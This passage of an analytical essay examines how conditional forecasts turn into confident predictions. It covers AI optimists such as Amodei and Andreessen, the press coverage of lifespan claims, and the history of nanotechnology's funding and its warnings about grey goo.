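| People survive their mistakes and can correct them | Nobody in particular | Mostly unstated |

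Andreessen is therefore a conditional optimist about government and close to what Romer called a complacent optimist about AI. The last three conditions in the table may hold, and for most past technologies they roughly did. But critics have trouble testing conditions that advocates don't state. Bayeslord told Andreessen that the movement's founders had been too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals and had simply published their principles. He said that being hard to read had helped the movement by reducing the "attack surface area".

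## How does "if" become "will" in public argument?

Andreessen left most of his conditions unstated. Other writers state a condition but later drop it, or their readers overlook it. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) studied how this happens in debates about human enhancement, such as brain implants and treatments that end ageing. These arguments start with a technology that might be possible, then move to a consequence that seems to need attention now. By the time people discuss the consequence, they are treating the technology as inevitable.

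One of Nordmann's examples is the claim that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. He accepted this as true and perfectly legitimate. But it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality reasonably soon is complicit in murder. People then seem to have a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

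The "if" shifts from the technology to the doubter, and an accusation replaces the question that followed it. The argument no longer mentions the chance of success, although any duty to support the technology depends on it. Suppose a $1 billion research programme has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing a cure for ageing forward by a year, which would save 20 million lives. On average, the programme saves 20,000 lives. If the same money could save 200,000 people from malaria, funding the programme would be a bad mistake. With a 1-in-50 chance, the programme would save 400,000 lives on average and be the better choice.

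In her 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache pointed out that he hadn't attributed the accusation of murder to anyone. Nordmann had quoted the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, but only for the much milder claim that saving a life with medicine is no different from saving it by defeating ageing. Andreessen has since come closer to making the accusation. He called deaths that AI would have prevented if it hadn't been held back "a form of murder", but he was counting on cures that nobody had yet found.

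### Is speculation the problem?

Nordmann thought ethicists were wasting their limited attention on incredible futures. They discussed machines that would read people's thoughts but gave less scrutiny to deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with tremors and could also change their moods.

Roache thought he was blaming the wrong thing. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work might lead, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. A bad enough outcome can also be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. She called speculation a red herring and wanted people to concentrate on whatever does the most good. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (Michelfelder, 2011) added that speculating lets people raise questions they might otherwise never ask.

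In a book on nanoethics, the editors made a similar argument, suggesting that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied in *Mind the gap revisited* that this ignores what else ethicists could have done with the time. They wanted people to examine the "quality of promises", and observed that almost nobody had an incentive to hold promoters to account.

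Roache's and Nordmann's positions are closer than they look. Roache read Nordmann as asking scientists to be clear about what it would take to reach the futures they describe, and her own argument doesn't require anyone to drop an "if". She could accept both the calculation in the malaria example and Nordmann and Rip's point about time.

AI is a difficult case for Nordmann. One of his examples of bad reasoning was a 2006 passage in which Nick Bostrom wrote that nobody could safely assume human-level AI would not exist by 2050, so it was important to consider the possibility. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. His point about logic is fair, but AI systems now do original mathematics, and people who started thinking about human-level AI in 2006 were better prepared than people who waited for proof.

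### Which "if" goes missing

In Nordmann's examples, the condition is that the technology arrives. When hopeful writers discuss AI, the condition is usually that somebody makes it safe. Amodei's 2024 essay has both conditions, since Amodei asked readers to assume that powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon and left unaligned AI for discussions of risk.

People tend to drop the first condition when they see rapid progress. Nordmann quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through concentration. The patients could manage 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Adding the same amount each year would bring patients to about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while multiplying by the same factor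 would bring them to nearly 180,000. Ordinary speech runs at very roughly 700. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on what "similar" means. Nordmann also doubted that spelling by concentration was a step towards transmitting thoughts at all.

People also drop the safety condition by treating the arrival of the technology as the moment when the benefits begin. "Once we have AGI, we will cure cancer" is conditional on AGI arriving but leaves out the need for it to be safe.

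Someone who forgets that a technology may never arrive wastes money and attention, but someone who forgets that it may not be safe might help bring about a disaster. Progress corrects only the first mistake. Suppose the chance that powerful AI arrives is 0.3, and the chance that it is safe if it arrives is 0.6. A person who drops both conditions thinks the benefits are certain when the real chance is 0.18. If AI then arrives, the chance rises to 0.6, and the person still overestimates it by 0.4. They may also be more confident than before, because they were right about the arrival.

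### The grammar of the future

Nordmann noted that Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who specialises in technology assessment, had paid close attention to the difference between "constative" and "conditional" futures. A writer using the constative future describes a coming event as if it were already a fact, while one using the conditional future describes what could happen and what it depends on.

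Grunwald found many constative sentences in a 2002 American report on "converging technologies". Its contributors wrote that fast interfaces between brains and machines "will transform work in factories". A reader might question whether factories will change that much, but is less likely to ask whether the interfaces will exist, because they are the subject of the sentence. "Superintelligence will cure cancer" has the same structure. Adding "aligned" at the start would restore the safety condition, but one adjective is easy to miss.

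A small word can also make a possibility sound like a certainty. Nordmann quoted James Wilsdon, a supporter of open democratic debate about technology, who wrote of enhancement technologies "as" they start moving from science fiction into the laboratory and eventually the marketplace. With "if" in place of "as", the sentence would have been about a possibility. Nordmann also criticised a 2006 Guardian article that described people in 30 years' time living to 110 and using brain implants. The journalist assured readers that this was not at all far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios, but the existence of wilder predictions doesn't make this one likely.

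Warnings lose their conditions too. The computer scientist Bill Joy called his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and Grunwald observed that this title leaves open only the question of why. The essay itself is much more tentative, but Grunwald thought its great influence probably owed more to the title than to the careful wording. Even a 2004 European report that Nordmann coordinated switches between "will", "could" and recommendations within its short summary.

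"Will" is sometimes the right word, and people have to act on forecasts whether or not they come true. Grunwald's example is officials who build schools and hire teachers based on statements about the future. He objects that writers leave out their assumptions about how the future works. *No Future for Nanotechnology* (Nordmann, 2008) sets out the three assumptions that Grunwald distinguishes. The future may already be fixed, so that people can only predict it. It may be open, so that people's decisions make it. Or the past may limit it without determining it. Grunwald doesn't choose between them, but he thinks anyone who has to act must suppose that people can shape technology. He also notes that if a perfect forecast were possible, "it would have no use". The constative future best fits the view that the future is fixed, which leaves no point in giving anyone a condition to meet.

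### One prediction, retold

Amodei's forecast about medicine went through several of these changes. In the 2024 essay, he first guessed that powerful AI "could" speed up discoveries enough to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. A few paragraphs later, he summed up his "basic prediction" that AI-enabled biology "will allow us to compress" that progress. He had changed "could" to "will" himself, before anyone else quoted him. He then named the idea the "compressed 21st century", which has no "if" in it and suggests the full 100 years. He did repeat there that the period starts after someone develops powerful AI. But the safety condition appeared only in the opening paragraphs, so anyone who quoted only the prediction would have left it out.

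The wording changed again in January 2025, when Amodei spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Gizmodo, he warned that this was not a very exact science, then guessed that "if we really get this AI stuff right", biology and similar fields could make a century of progress in ten years or even five. Putting the condition in the same sentence as the prediction was an improvement, but he no longer included the 50-year end of his range.

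That matters because Amodei's argument for longer lives depends on a full century of progress. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, so another century of progress might double it again, from 75 to 150. At the same percentage rate, 50 years of progress would raise it only to about 106. Amodei said in Davos that a doubling was "not at all crazy", and that if AI could speed things up, people "may be able to" achieve it in five to ten years.

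Several outlets then repeated the prediction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* and the technology sites Gizmodo and TechSpot reported what he had said about lifespans. The World Economic Forum summarised the broader claim in a caption. The Ukrainian news site Novyny.LIVE retold Gizmodo's story as *Anthropic stated that AI would double human lifespan*.

| Where | Wording | What changed |
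|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, caption | A century of progress in science "could be achieved by AI in just 5 or 10 years" | No condition, and biology has become science |
| PYMNTS, headline | Amodei "sees" AI advances doubling lifespans | No condition and no date |
| TechSpot, opening paragraph | AI "will help double human lifespans within five to ten years" | "May" has become "will" |
| Gizmodo, headline | AI "will" double lifespans within a decade | "May" has become "will", with no condition |
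| Novyny.LIVE, headline | Anthropic "stated" that AI would double lifespan | One person's guess has become a company's statement |

Two of the strongest versions came from writers who didn't believe the claim. Gizmodo called it hilarious in a headline, and TechSpot accused Amodei of inflating what AI can do. TechSpot used "could" in its headline but "will" in its opening paragraph. Promoters have a reason to drop a condition, and so do critics, because an unconditional claim is easier to mock.

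"Within a decade" also omits the starting date. In the essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. In Davos, Amodei guessed that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which would put the medical progress between 2031 and 2037. If such AI took until 2035, the same prediction would point to 2040 at the earliest. The fixed deadline therefore depends on his being right about when AI will arrive. Nor could anyone confirm a doubled lifespan by that deadline, because a person who is 75 when the treatments arrive would have to live another 75 years to show that they work. Within the decade, researchers could have at most good evidence from biological markers of ageing, which Amodei thought they would need.

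Headline writers can also turn a thought experiment into a forecast. In his 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to "suppose" that a country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to "imagine" that it had, say, 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He added that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported this under a headline that replaced the one imagined country with every AI cluster, each of which "will have" the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners. The article's first sentence was more careful, describing AI that "may" pose a grave threat to national security.

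### The strong claim and the safe one

Sometimes a speaker keeps both the "if" and the "will" versions of a claim and switches between them. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a type of castle. The speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend when someone challenges it, and returns to the bold claim after the challenger leaves.

Nordmann found a similar mix of modest and bold claims in the bioethicist Arthur Caplan's defence of human enhancement. Caplan said that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport were all attempts to transcend human nature. The modest claim, which nobody denies, is that people have always used technology to improve their lives. The bold one is that technology will soon produce people without ordinary human limits. Nordmann replied that plumbing made the world easier to live in but left people's bodies as limited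 as before, so its history is no evidence that those limits will soon disappear.

A speaker could use Amodei's remarks in Davos to make a bold claim and then retreat to a modest one. They might announce that AI will double lifespans in ten years and, when a doctor objects, say only that a doubling is "not at all crazy". The second claim is much weaker, since plenty of things that aren't crazy never happen. Amodei himself made the modest statement first and hedged the bold one in the same answer, so it would be unfair to accuse him of retreating. A listener can catch a speaker who does retreat by asking which version they want people to act on. An investor or a health minister who plans around a doubled lifespan needs the bold claim to be true.

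Advocates can also protect a bold claim by making doubters prove their case. Nordmann thought Bostrom and Toby Ord did this by suggesting that much of the opposition to enhancement might come from an irrational preference for the way things are. He compared their approach unfavourably with the debate over climate change, where people who want action have to show that the threat is real. Bostrom and Ord had evidence that this bias exists, but a person who is biased against a technology can still be right that it won't arrive soon.

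### Cancer in eight years

Governments make similar promises. In October 2025, *The U.S. just bet $1 billion* (Roytburg, 2025) reported on an American government plan for AI supercomputers. According to the headline, the government was betting that the machines can turn most cancers from "death sentences" into "manageable conditions" within eight years. This is a smaller promise than Amodei's fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, but the eight years had already begun, whereas his timeline starts when powerful AI arrives.

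The word "bet" at least implies that the plan might fail. In the caption below the headline, the scientist Trey Ideker said that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer in eight years, but he answered "No" when asked whether AI alone would solve it. He didn't list what else it would take, but drugs, trials and hospitals are obvious candidates, and $1 billion spent on computers doesn't buy those. A politician who repeated only the headline would be promising patients something Ideker had carefully avoided saying.

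The American government has made this kind of promise before. In a 2004 brochure, the National Cancer Institute presented nanotechnology as a route to big advances, and Nordmann cited the brochure as an example of people envisioning a cure for cancer by 2015. Cancer patients are the people least able to read a target date as a figure of speech, and Sidney Wolfe, of the campaign group Public Citizen, objected in 2006 that such promises were insensitive to their hopes and fears.

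Companies can blur a condition by putting an old prediction next to a new product. In early 2026, Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life-science partnerships, had taken inspiration from Amodei's essay, and quoted its line about compressing progress. But the laboratories were using Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, which are useful jobs that can otherwise take years. Amodei's essay described a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments, and he stressed that he did not mean AI as merely a tool for analysing data. A reader could easily conclude that the compressed century had already begun, although neither Cool nor Fortune claimed that.

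Amodei has since been blunter about the gap between promise and delivery. The investment platform Webull reported that he thinks the public's scepticism reflects a "crisis of trust", that AI companies have not yet delivered on their biggest promises, and that "actually curing cancer" would win people over. Elon Musk replied on X, "AI will do it", turning a condition that companies must meet before they deserve trust into an unconditional prediction.

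### Conditions that survived

Some outlets kept the condition Amodei stated at Davos. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025), a repost of the PYMNTS story, includes "if we really get this AI stuff right" in its first sentence. Further down, PYMNTS kept Amodei's other "ifs" and mentioned clinical trials and regulatory approval. Gizmodo also printed the condition but left it out of the headline. These are only a few articles, but they suggest that journalists will keep a condition if it is short and sits inside the sentence they want to quote.

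The widely repeated condition is also very vague. Getting "this AI stuff right" could mean making AI powerful enough to do biology, making it safe, or both, without indicating what anyone should do. The specific conditions in Amodei's 2026 essay, such as transparency laws and limits on chip sales, would be far harder to fit into a quotation.

Summaries can do better, because their writers have room to choose what to include. One online summary of Amodei's 2024 essay says AI "could" compress a century of progress into 5 to 10 years "after its development" and mentions that distributing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort, but it leaves out the 50-year end of the range. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quoted the prediction in full, including the words "my basic prediction", and called the vision inspiring before qualifying it. Amodei's later writing still treats the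 arrival of powerful AI as conditional. A 2026 piece on policy says people are "likely" to get powerful AI if AI's scaling laws continue for another year or two.

Nordmann's best example of an "if" that did not become "will" was global warming. Told that the sea would cover the Netherlands within a few decades if current trends continued, people asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than working out an ethics for life under water. Nordmann thought that foreshortening a conditional partly means skipping such questions about the present. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about one of his talks, also reports his plea for scientists to say publicly which things are physically possible and which are technically feasible.

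Similarly, AI will solve climate change only if it helps people invent or improve clean technology, people build enough of it, and they burn less fossil fuel as a result. Romer's argument about carbon prices suggests that the last step won't follow automatically, because cheap innovation also helps companies extract more fuel.

Suppose a unit of clean energy costs $100 and a unit of fossil energy costs $90. If AI cuts both costs by 20%, clean energy costs $80 and fossil energy costs $72, so fossil energy is still cheaper. A $9 carbon tax without AI isn't enough either, since fossil energy would cost $99. With both, clean energy costs $80 and fossil energy costs $81, so buyers have a reason to switch. AI could therefore make the difference in this example, but only if a government has passed the tax. The example also leaves out the electricity AI uses, which anyone checking such a claim would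 have to account for.

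## What happened to the warnings in nanotechnology's public promise?

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In less than two decades, it went from the subject of a popular book to an American government programme costing about a billion dollars a year. The book, K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), contained warnings as well as promises. In the year it was published, Drexler helped to found the Foresight Institute, which now runs the Existential Hope programme. He came to the subject as a futurist rather than a laboratory scientist. According to *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004), as a student at MIT he was a protégé of the space-travel visionary Gerard O'Neill and the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky.

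Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which means building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they collide by chance. Drexler's machines would hold a reactive molecule, press it against a chosen spot and fetch the next one, like robots on an assembly line. Living cells suggest that something like this is possible, since their ribosomes are molecular machines that build proteins by following genetic instructions. The 1986 book described machines called assemblers that could make almost anything, including more assemblers.

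Both the abundance and the danger come from this copying. In one of Drexler's examples, a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy then does the same. In ten hours the number of machines doubles 36 times, so one machine becomes about 69 billion. Factories that multiply like this could make goods extremely cheaply. But if such machines could feed on ordinary matter and somebody let them loose, they might consume the living world. People came to call this accident "grey goo".

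The book has chapters called "Engines of Abundance" and "Engines of Healing", and its third part, "Dangers and Hopes", begins with "Engines of Destruction" and "Strategies and Survival". Drexler's strategies included sealed laboratories for early experiments, assemblers that could make only a limited range of things, and "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. He also wanted better institutions for settling technical disputes, so that the public could find out which dangers were real. These conditions were usable because they described things people could build or set up.

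### How the promise reached Congress

In *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), the historian Patrick McCray traces how nanotechnology won its funding. He recounts that Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to a hearing in June 1992 on technologies for a sustainable world. Drexler testified that controlling matter molecule by molecule could lead to manufacturing that was "cleaner and more efficient than anything we know today". He said it could raise living standards worldwide while using fewer resources. McCray quotes only benefits from this testimony, as one would expect from a hearing about helping the environment.

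Other enthusiasts went much further. One claimed in 1995 that nanotechnology could make people immortal. That year, the chemist David Jones wrote that until somebody answered the scientific questions, nanotechnology would remain an exhibit in the "freak-show" of boundlessly optimistic forecasting. Critics also complained that the enthusiasts were using up public trust that laboratory scientists had earned.

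Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, wanted to rescue the field from these exaggerations. He had started with a programme of about $3 million in 1991. In 1997 he helped organise a workshop that compared American research with work in Japan and Europe. Its sober report described what laboratories were doing and noted that the American government was spending $115 million a year without much coordination.

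The grand promises returned once Roco and his allies needed a large budget. In April 1998 Neal Lane, who became President Clinton's science adviser that year, told a House subcommittee that nanoscale research was the field most likely to produce tomorrow's breakthroughs. He spoke of manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray thinks came straight from Drexler. In June 1999 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley told Congress that scientists felt they were "about to enter a golden new era". Smalley, who had cancer, also spoke of medical breakthroughs.

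Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil 2005) reports that he asked Congress to raise funding from $270 million in 2000 to $495 million in 2001. Lane and Kalil write that Congress provided $422 million, while McCray gives a figure of about $465 million. By 2004, federal agencies were distributing almost $1 billion a year.

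McCray considered the utopian predictions an especially powerful reason for this success, but he gave several others. The Cold War had ended, so scientists could no longer justify basic research as a defence against communism, and politicians were worried about competition from Japan and Europe. The initiative also spread its money across many states and disciplines, unlike the cancelled Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that would have benefited one state and a small group of researchers. Senator Trent Lott, who liked the idea that some of the new research centres might go to states like his own Mississippi, could have voted for the initiative without believing any prediction about a new industrial revolution.

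### A library in a sugar cube

One image from the campaign shows how a promise can lose its warnings without anyone arguing against them. Summaries of *Engines of Creation* often credit Drexler with the idea of fitting the Library of Congress onto a chip the size of a sugar cube. In a 1959 lecture that nanotechnologists treat as the start of their field, the physicist Richard Feynman had already estimated that all the books in the world, about 24 million volumes, could fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. A sugar cube one centimetre wide has nearly half a million times that volume.

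Lane and his White House colleague Thomas Kalil worked with researchers in 1999 to choose "grand challenges" that were ambitious, plausible and easy to explain to the public. One was to store the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. In his speech, Clinton asked his audience to imagine such a device, materials ten times as strong as steel, and tests that could find tumours only a few cells in size.

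Drexler's book had chapters on the dangers as well as the abundance. Clinton's listeners heard no such warnings, and the image of a small library gave them no reason to look for any, because it seemed harmless. The image also no longer depended on assemblers. A common estimate puts the text of the library's books at about 10 terabytes. Ordinary chipmaking now produces fingernail-sized memory cards that hold two terabytes each, so five of them could store the text in less than a cubic centimetre, though the library's films, maps and recordings would need far more space.

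Clinton did keep one condition, saying that some of the goals would take 20 years or more and that this was "precisely why" the federal government had such a critical role. The long wait strengthened the case for public money, so he had a good reason to mention it. A reminder that assemblers might be dangerous would not have helped him in the same way.

### Joy's warning and Smalley's denial

Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* came out in *Wired* in April 2000, while Congress was considering the budget. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He argued that nuclear weapons need the resources of a state, but private companies would make genetics, nanotechnology and robotics cheap and widely available. He feared that self-replicating assemblers could destroy the living world. Joy took this danger from Drexler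 but rejected the main defence against it, an active shield, because he thought the shield might itself attack living things. He wanted researchers to stop work on the most dangerous technologies.

Congress funded the initiative a few months later. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's concerns affected the debate that summer. Advocates had some reason to worry. At a hearing in May, Senator Christopher Bond mentioned the "hysteria and fear" surrounding genetically modified food, and it was easy to imagine nanotechnology provoking the same reaction. But the lawmakers' recorded doubts were mostly about whether so many agencies could manage the money without duplicating work. One participant in the campaign told McCray that vocal support from industry, especially chipmakers, was critical.

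Lane and Kalil remembered very little opposition. They wrote that most scientists disagreed with Joy's specific scenarios, but they accepted that small groups were gaining more destructive power. McCray says in a note that Joy's essay, which had called for an end to some research, encouraged policymakers to stress the need for studies of environmental and social risks. The research it helped bring about was mostly on less dramatic dangers than the ones Joy described.

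Smalley responded to the danger differently, by arguing that assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine that controlled all of them would need several fingers in a tiny space. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atom they were carrying might stick to them.

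Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that nobody had proposed such fingers. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, holds molecules in the right position to react without gripping every atom. The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December. According to the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said enzymes need a liquid, usually water, so such machines could make little beyond the "meat and bone of biology".

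The Foresight Institute, Drexler's own organisation and so hardly neutral, answered that chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes work in solvents other than water, with almost no water present. A few work on vapours. Its allies had also calculated how a molecular tool could place carbon on a diamond surface. In one design, the tool bonds to the surface, twists by 90 degrees to break one of its bonds with the carbon, then pulls away and leaves the carbon behind.

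The enzyme evidence is a good answer to Smalley's point about water. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could build a factory, because a factory has to repeat such steps an enormous number of times. Suppose a part needs a million placements and a machine makes one mistake in every million. The chance of a perfect part is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

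If it makes one mistake in every 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.005%. A good design might tolerate or correct some errors, but showing that a single step is possible doesn't establish how often it would go wrong.

Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Rudy Baum, an editor at the magazine, observed that Smalley's objections went beyond science and that Smalley thought talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology.

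If assemblers are impossible, the fear of grey goo is unfounded, but so is the hope of making almost anything cheaply. Better drugs, coatings and computer chips don't depend on assemblers. Rosa Wang of the Foresight Institute argued that people who tried to calm fears by denying that molecular manufacturing was feasible were also denying the revolutionary benefits that had created much of the excitement about the initiative. She had a point, because the field's supporters had drawn some of their excitement from Drexler's ideas, and their leading scientific spokesman now said that Drexler's machines could not exist.

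### The study that Congress removed

In 2003 the House version of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act called for a study of molecular manufacturing that would examine the main scientific and technical barriers and estimate how long it might take. The final Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December, instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. Researchers had already used self-assembly to make nanoscale devices.

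Rawstern (2003), in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, collected reactions to the change, most of them hostile. Paul Holister, who edited a nanotechnology newsletter, first assumed that politicians had confused two similar terms, but later concluded that the change was deliberate. He compared the new study to one on whether a sharp knife could sharpen a stick. He also noticed that the Act still treated "grey goo", the escape of self-replicating machines into the wild, as a serious risk. Congress had therefore kept the warning but cut the study that might have shown whether anyone could build such machines.

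The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had lobbied for the change. One of its leaders said the alliance had told Senator John McCain's staff that the section on molecular manufacturing was troublesome. The alliance wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with fairly clear market potential in the next 15 years or so. Its newsletter openly celebrated the removal of an "elaborate feasibility study" of Drexler's ideas, yet its executive director, Mark Modzelewski, mocked critics for inventing a "devious cabal" that had pulled the research from the bill.

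The 15-year limit is hard to reconcile with the original argument for the initiative. Clinton had said that government should fund this research because some of its goals were 20 or more years away, but by the alliance's standard, that distance was a reason not to fund even a study.

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who supported Drexler, charitably suggested that the industry may have behaved this way because it thought people used to stain-resistant trousers and useful medical devices would be less likely to panic about grey goo. On this view, engineers should get the Wright brothers' aeroplane flying before anyone worries about nuclear missiles. Reynolds doubted the strategy would work, because avoiding public debate had not worked well for other technologies.

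When a National Research Council committee reviewed the initiative at Congress's request in 2006, it looked at molecular manufacturing anyway and examined *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book. Drexler (2006) quotes the committee in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of his first book, as writing that features such as error rates, speed and energy efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

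Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgment after 20 years. It was partly good news for him, since the committee did not call his machines impossible, but it did not say they would work either. The result suggests that the study in the House bill would have mattered less than its supporters hoped. A one-time study in 2004 could not have settled a question that calculations still could not settle in 2006. It could have recommended experiments two years earlier, though the recommendation alone might not have led to funding for them.

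### Fear for funding, or weak science?

Drexler argued in *Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2004) that researchers from many fields had used the excitement about his and Feynman's vision to attract money. He said they then defined nanotechnology to exclude that vision, partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with their funding. In his 2006 letter to readers, he wrote that the initiative's founders had taken care to invite "not one speaker" and spend "not one dime" on molecular manufacturing.

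The statements by Smalley and Baum show that fear of the public motivated some people. But scientists were already trying to separate themselves from Drexler in the mid-1990s, years before Joy's essay. They were embarrassed by promises of immortality and boundless wealth, and they thought the science behind these promises was poor. The split began as a quarrel over hype, so fear of grey goo can't explain it, though that fear may have widened it.

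The public was probably less frightened than the industry imagined. McCray cites a poll in which fewer than 30% of people had heard of nanotechnology. *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller about swarms of hostile nanomachines, probably alarmed some readers, but most people had not yet formed an opinion of nanotechnology that it could change.

Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote the Soft Machines blog, said in comments published by The New Atlantis that the story of chemists hijacking Drexler's programme was misleading at almost every point. He thought that Feynman had offered a loose set of ideas rather than a plan, and that Drexler deserved more credit for originality than the story gives him. But Jones doubted Drexler's argument from living cells to tiny factories, and thought he had drawn the wrong lessons from biology. Biological machines work in warm water, where molecules constantly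 jostle them, and they depend on physical rules very different from those that govern gears and conveyor belts.

Jones also pointed out that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research. In China, Korea and Japan, he said, scientists simply followed the technology and did not care about the American quarrel. If American politics had been the only obstacle, researchers elsewhere might have made much more progress with assemblers than they did. This suggests that there were other obstacles but does not prove it, because scientists abroad also read American journals, and a Nobel laureate's scorn can discourage students in other countries too.

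IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* makes a similar argument. It notes that Drexler's allies kept publishing calculations while experiments remained rare. Philip Moriarty, a physicist in Britain, had obtained money for experiments, and the article asks why others could not do the same when the Singularity University, which taught people about the expected results of such technologies, had found sponsors during a financial crisis. The comparison with Moriarty is fair, but the one with the university is weaker, since a sponsor who will pay for lectures about the future may not want to pay for years of laboratory work that could fail.

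Fear and weak science could both have contributed and reinforced each other. A scientist who already doubted assemblers would have seen little harm in leaving them out, especially if talking about them might frighten voters. The doubts remained because few experiments were done without funding. Adam Keiper reported in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the basic experiments that the 2006 committee wanted. He sensibly argued for funding them whichever side was right. If the vision is feasible, people should pursue its benefits and watch for its dangers, and if it is fundamentally flawed, they should find out.

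In his 1986 chapters on finding the facts, Drexler called for institutions that could judge disputes like this one. Two decades later he complained that they still lagged far behind mass media that "treat dispute as a sport". This condition for a good future required no new physics, and the failure to meet it hurt his own case.

### The warning changes

Meanwhile, Drexler had changed his mind about what people should worry about. By 1992, when he published *Nanosystems*, he had concluded that tiny self-copying machines would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. He now proposed a nanofactory, a desktop machine in which molecular tools make small blocks and larger tools join them. A part removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket.

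The old image kept spreading for another decade. Drexler recalled in 2006 that the ideas that spread fastest "simplified, transmogrified, and sensationalized" what he had written. In 1986 he had explained that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and would be "useful but harmless". Films and video games left out this condition and showed the machines inevitably running wild, so Nordmann's foreshortening of the conditional affected the warning as well as the promise.

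In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on self-replicating machines. According to its abstract, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), nanofactories don't need such machines, and governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one. Someone could build one deliberately, but it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to try. Drexler and Phoenix worried more about weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract money. They wanted the danger to be considered in the context of military competition and arms control.

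This revised the warning and arguably made it more serious, since armies have an obvious reason to buy weapons and nobody has much reason to make grey goo. But the announcement concentrated on the reassuring half. The institute's press release said that Drexler had calmed fears. It referred to national security and to preventing "acts of aggression", but never mentioned weapons or arms control. The BBC's headline said that a nanotechnology guru had turned his back on goo. Anyone who followed only the headlines would have learned that the old danger was gone without hearing about the new one.

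Drexler's own letter in the 2006 edition has a similar gap. It doesn't mention arms control, though the danger chapters were still there later in the book. The part about the future describes cheap computers, medical devices and solar panels, and a plan to remove 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere using solar panels that would cover a square about 200 kilometres on each side. Drexler had estimated that the material would cost about a cent per square metre, or about $400 million in total. All of this depended on nanofactories that nobody had built, which the letter partly acknowledges by describing a path of further research.

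### The dangers that received money

The initiative paid some attention to risk. Its 2000 plan set aside about $28 million, or 6% of the requested money, for training workers and studying social and ethical questions. By 2005 the National Toxicology Program was testing several nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes, and the Environmental Protection Agency was funding research on where manufactured particles end up. Lane and Kalil wanted much more of this research. They wrote that the agency's work on these effects received less than 1% of the initiative's budget, and that failing to manage the health risks could halt the whole field.

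Toxic particles were easier to study than grey goo because companies were already making the materials, so toxicologists could test them on cells and animals. Insurers, who were still paying asbestos claims, were also asking about the costs. Vicki Colvin, who ran a research centre on the subject at Rice University, warned Congress in 2003 that nanotechnology could go from "wow" to "yuck", as genetically modified food had. Fear of a public backlash gave people a reason to fund toxicology as well as to keep quiet about assemblers.

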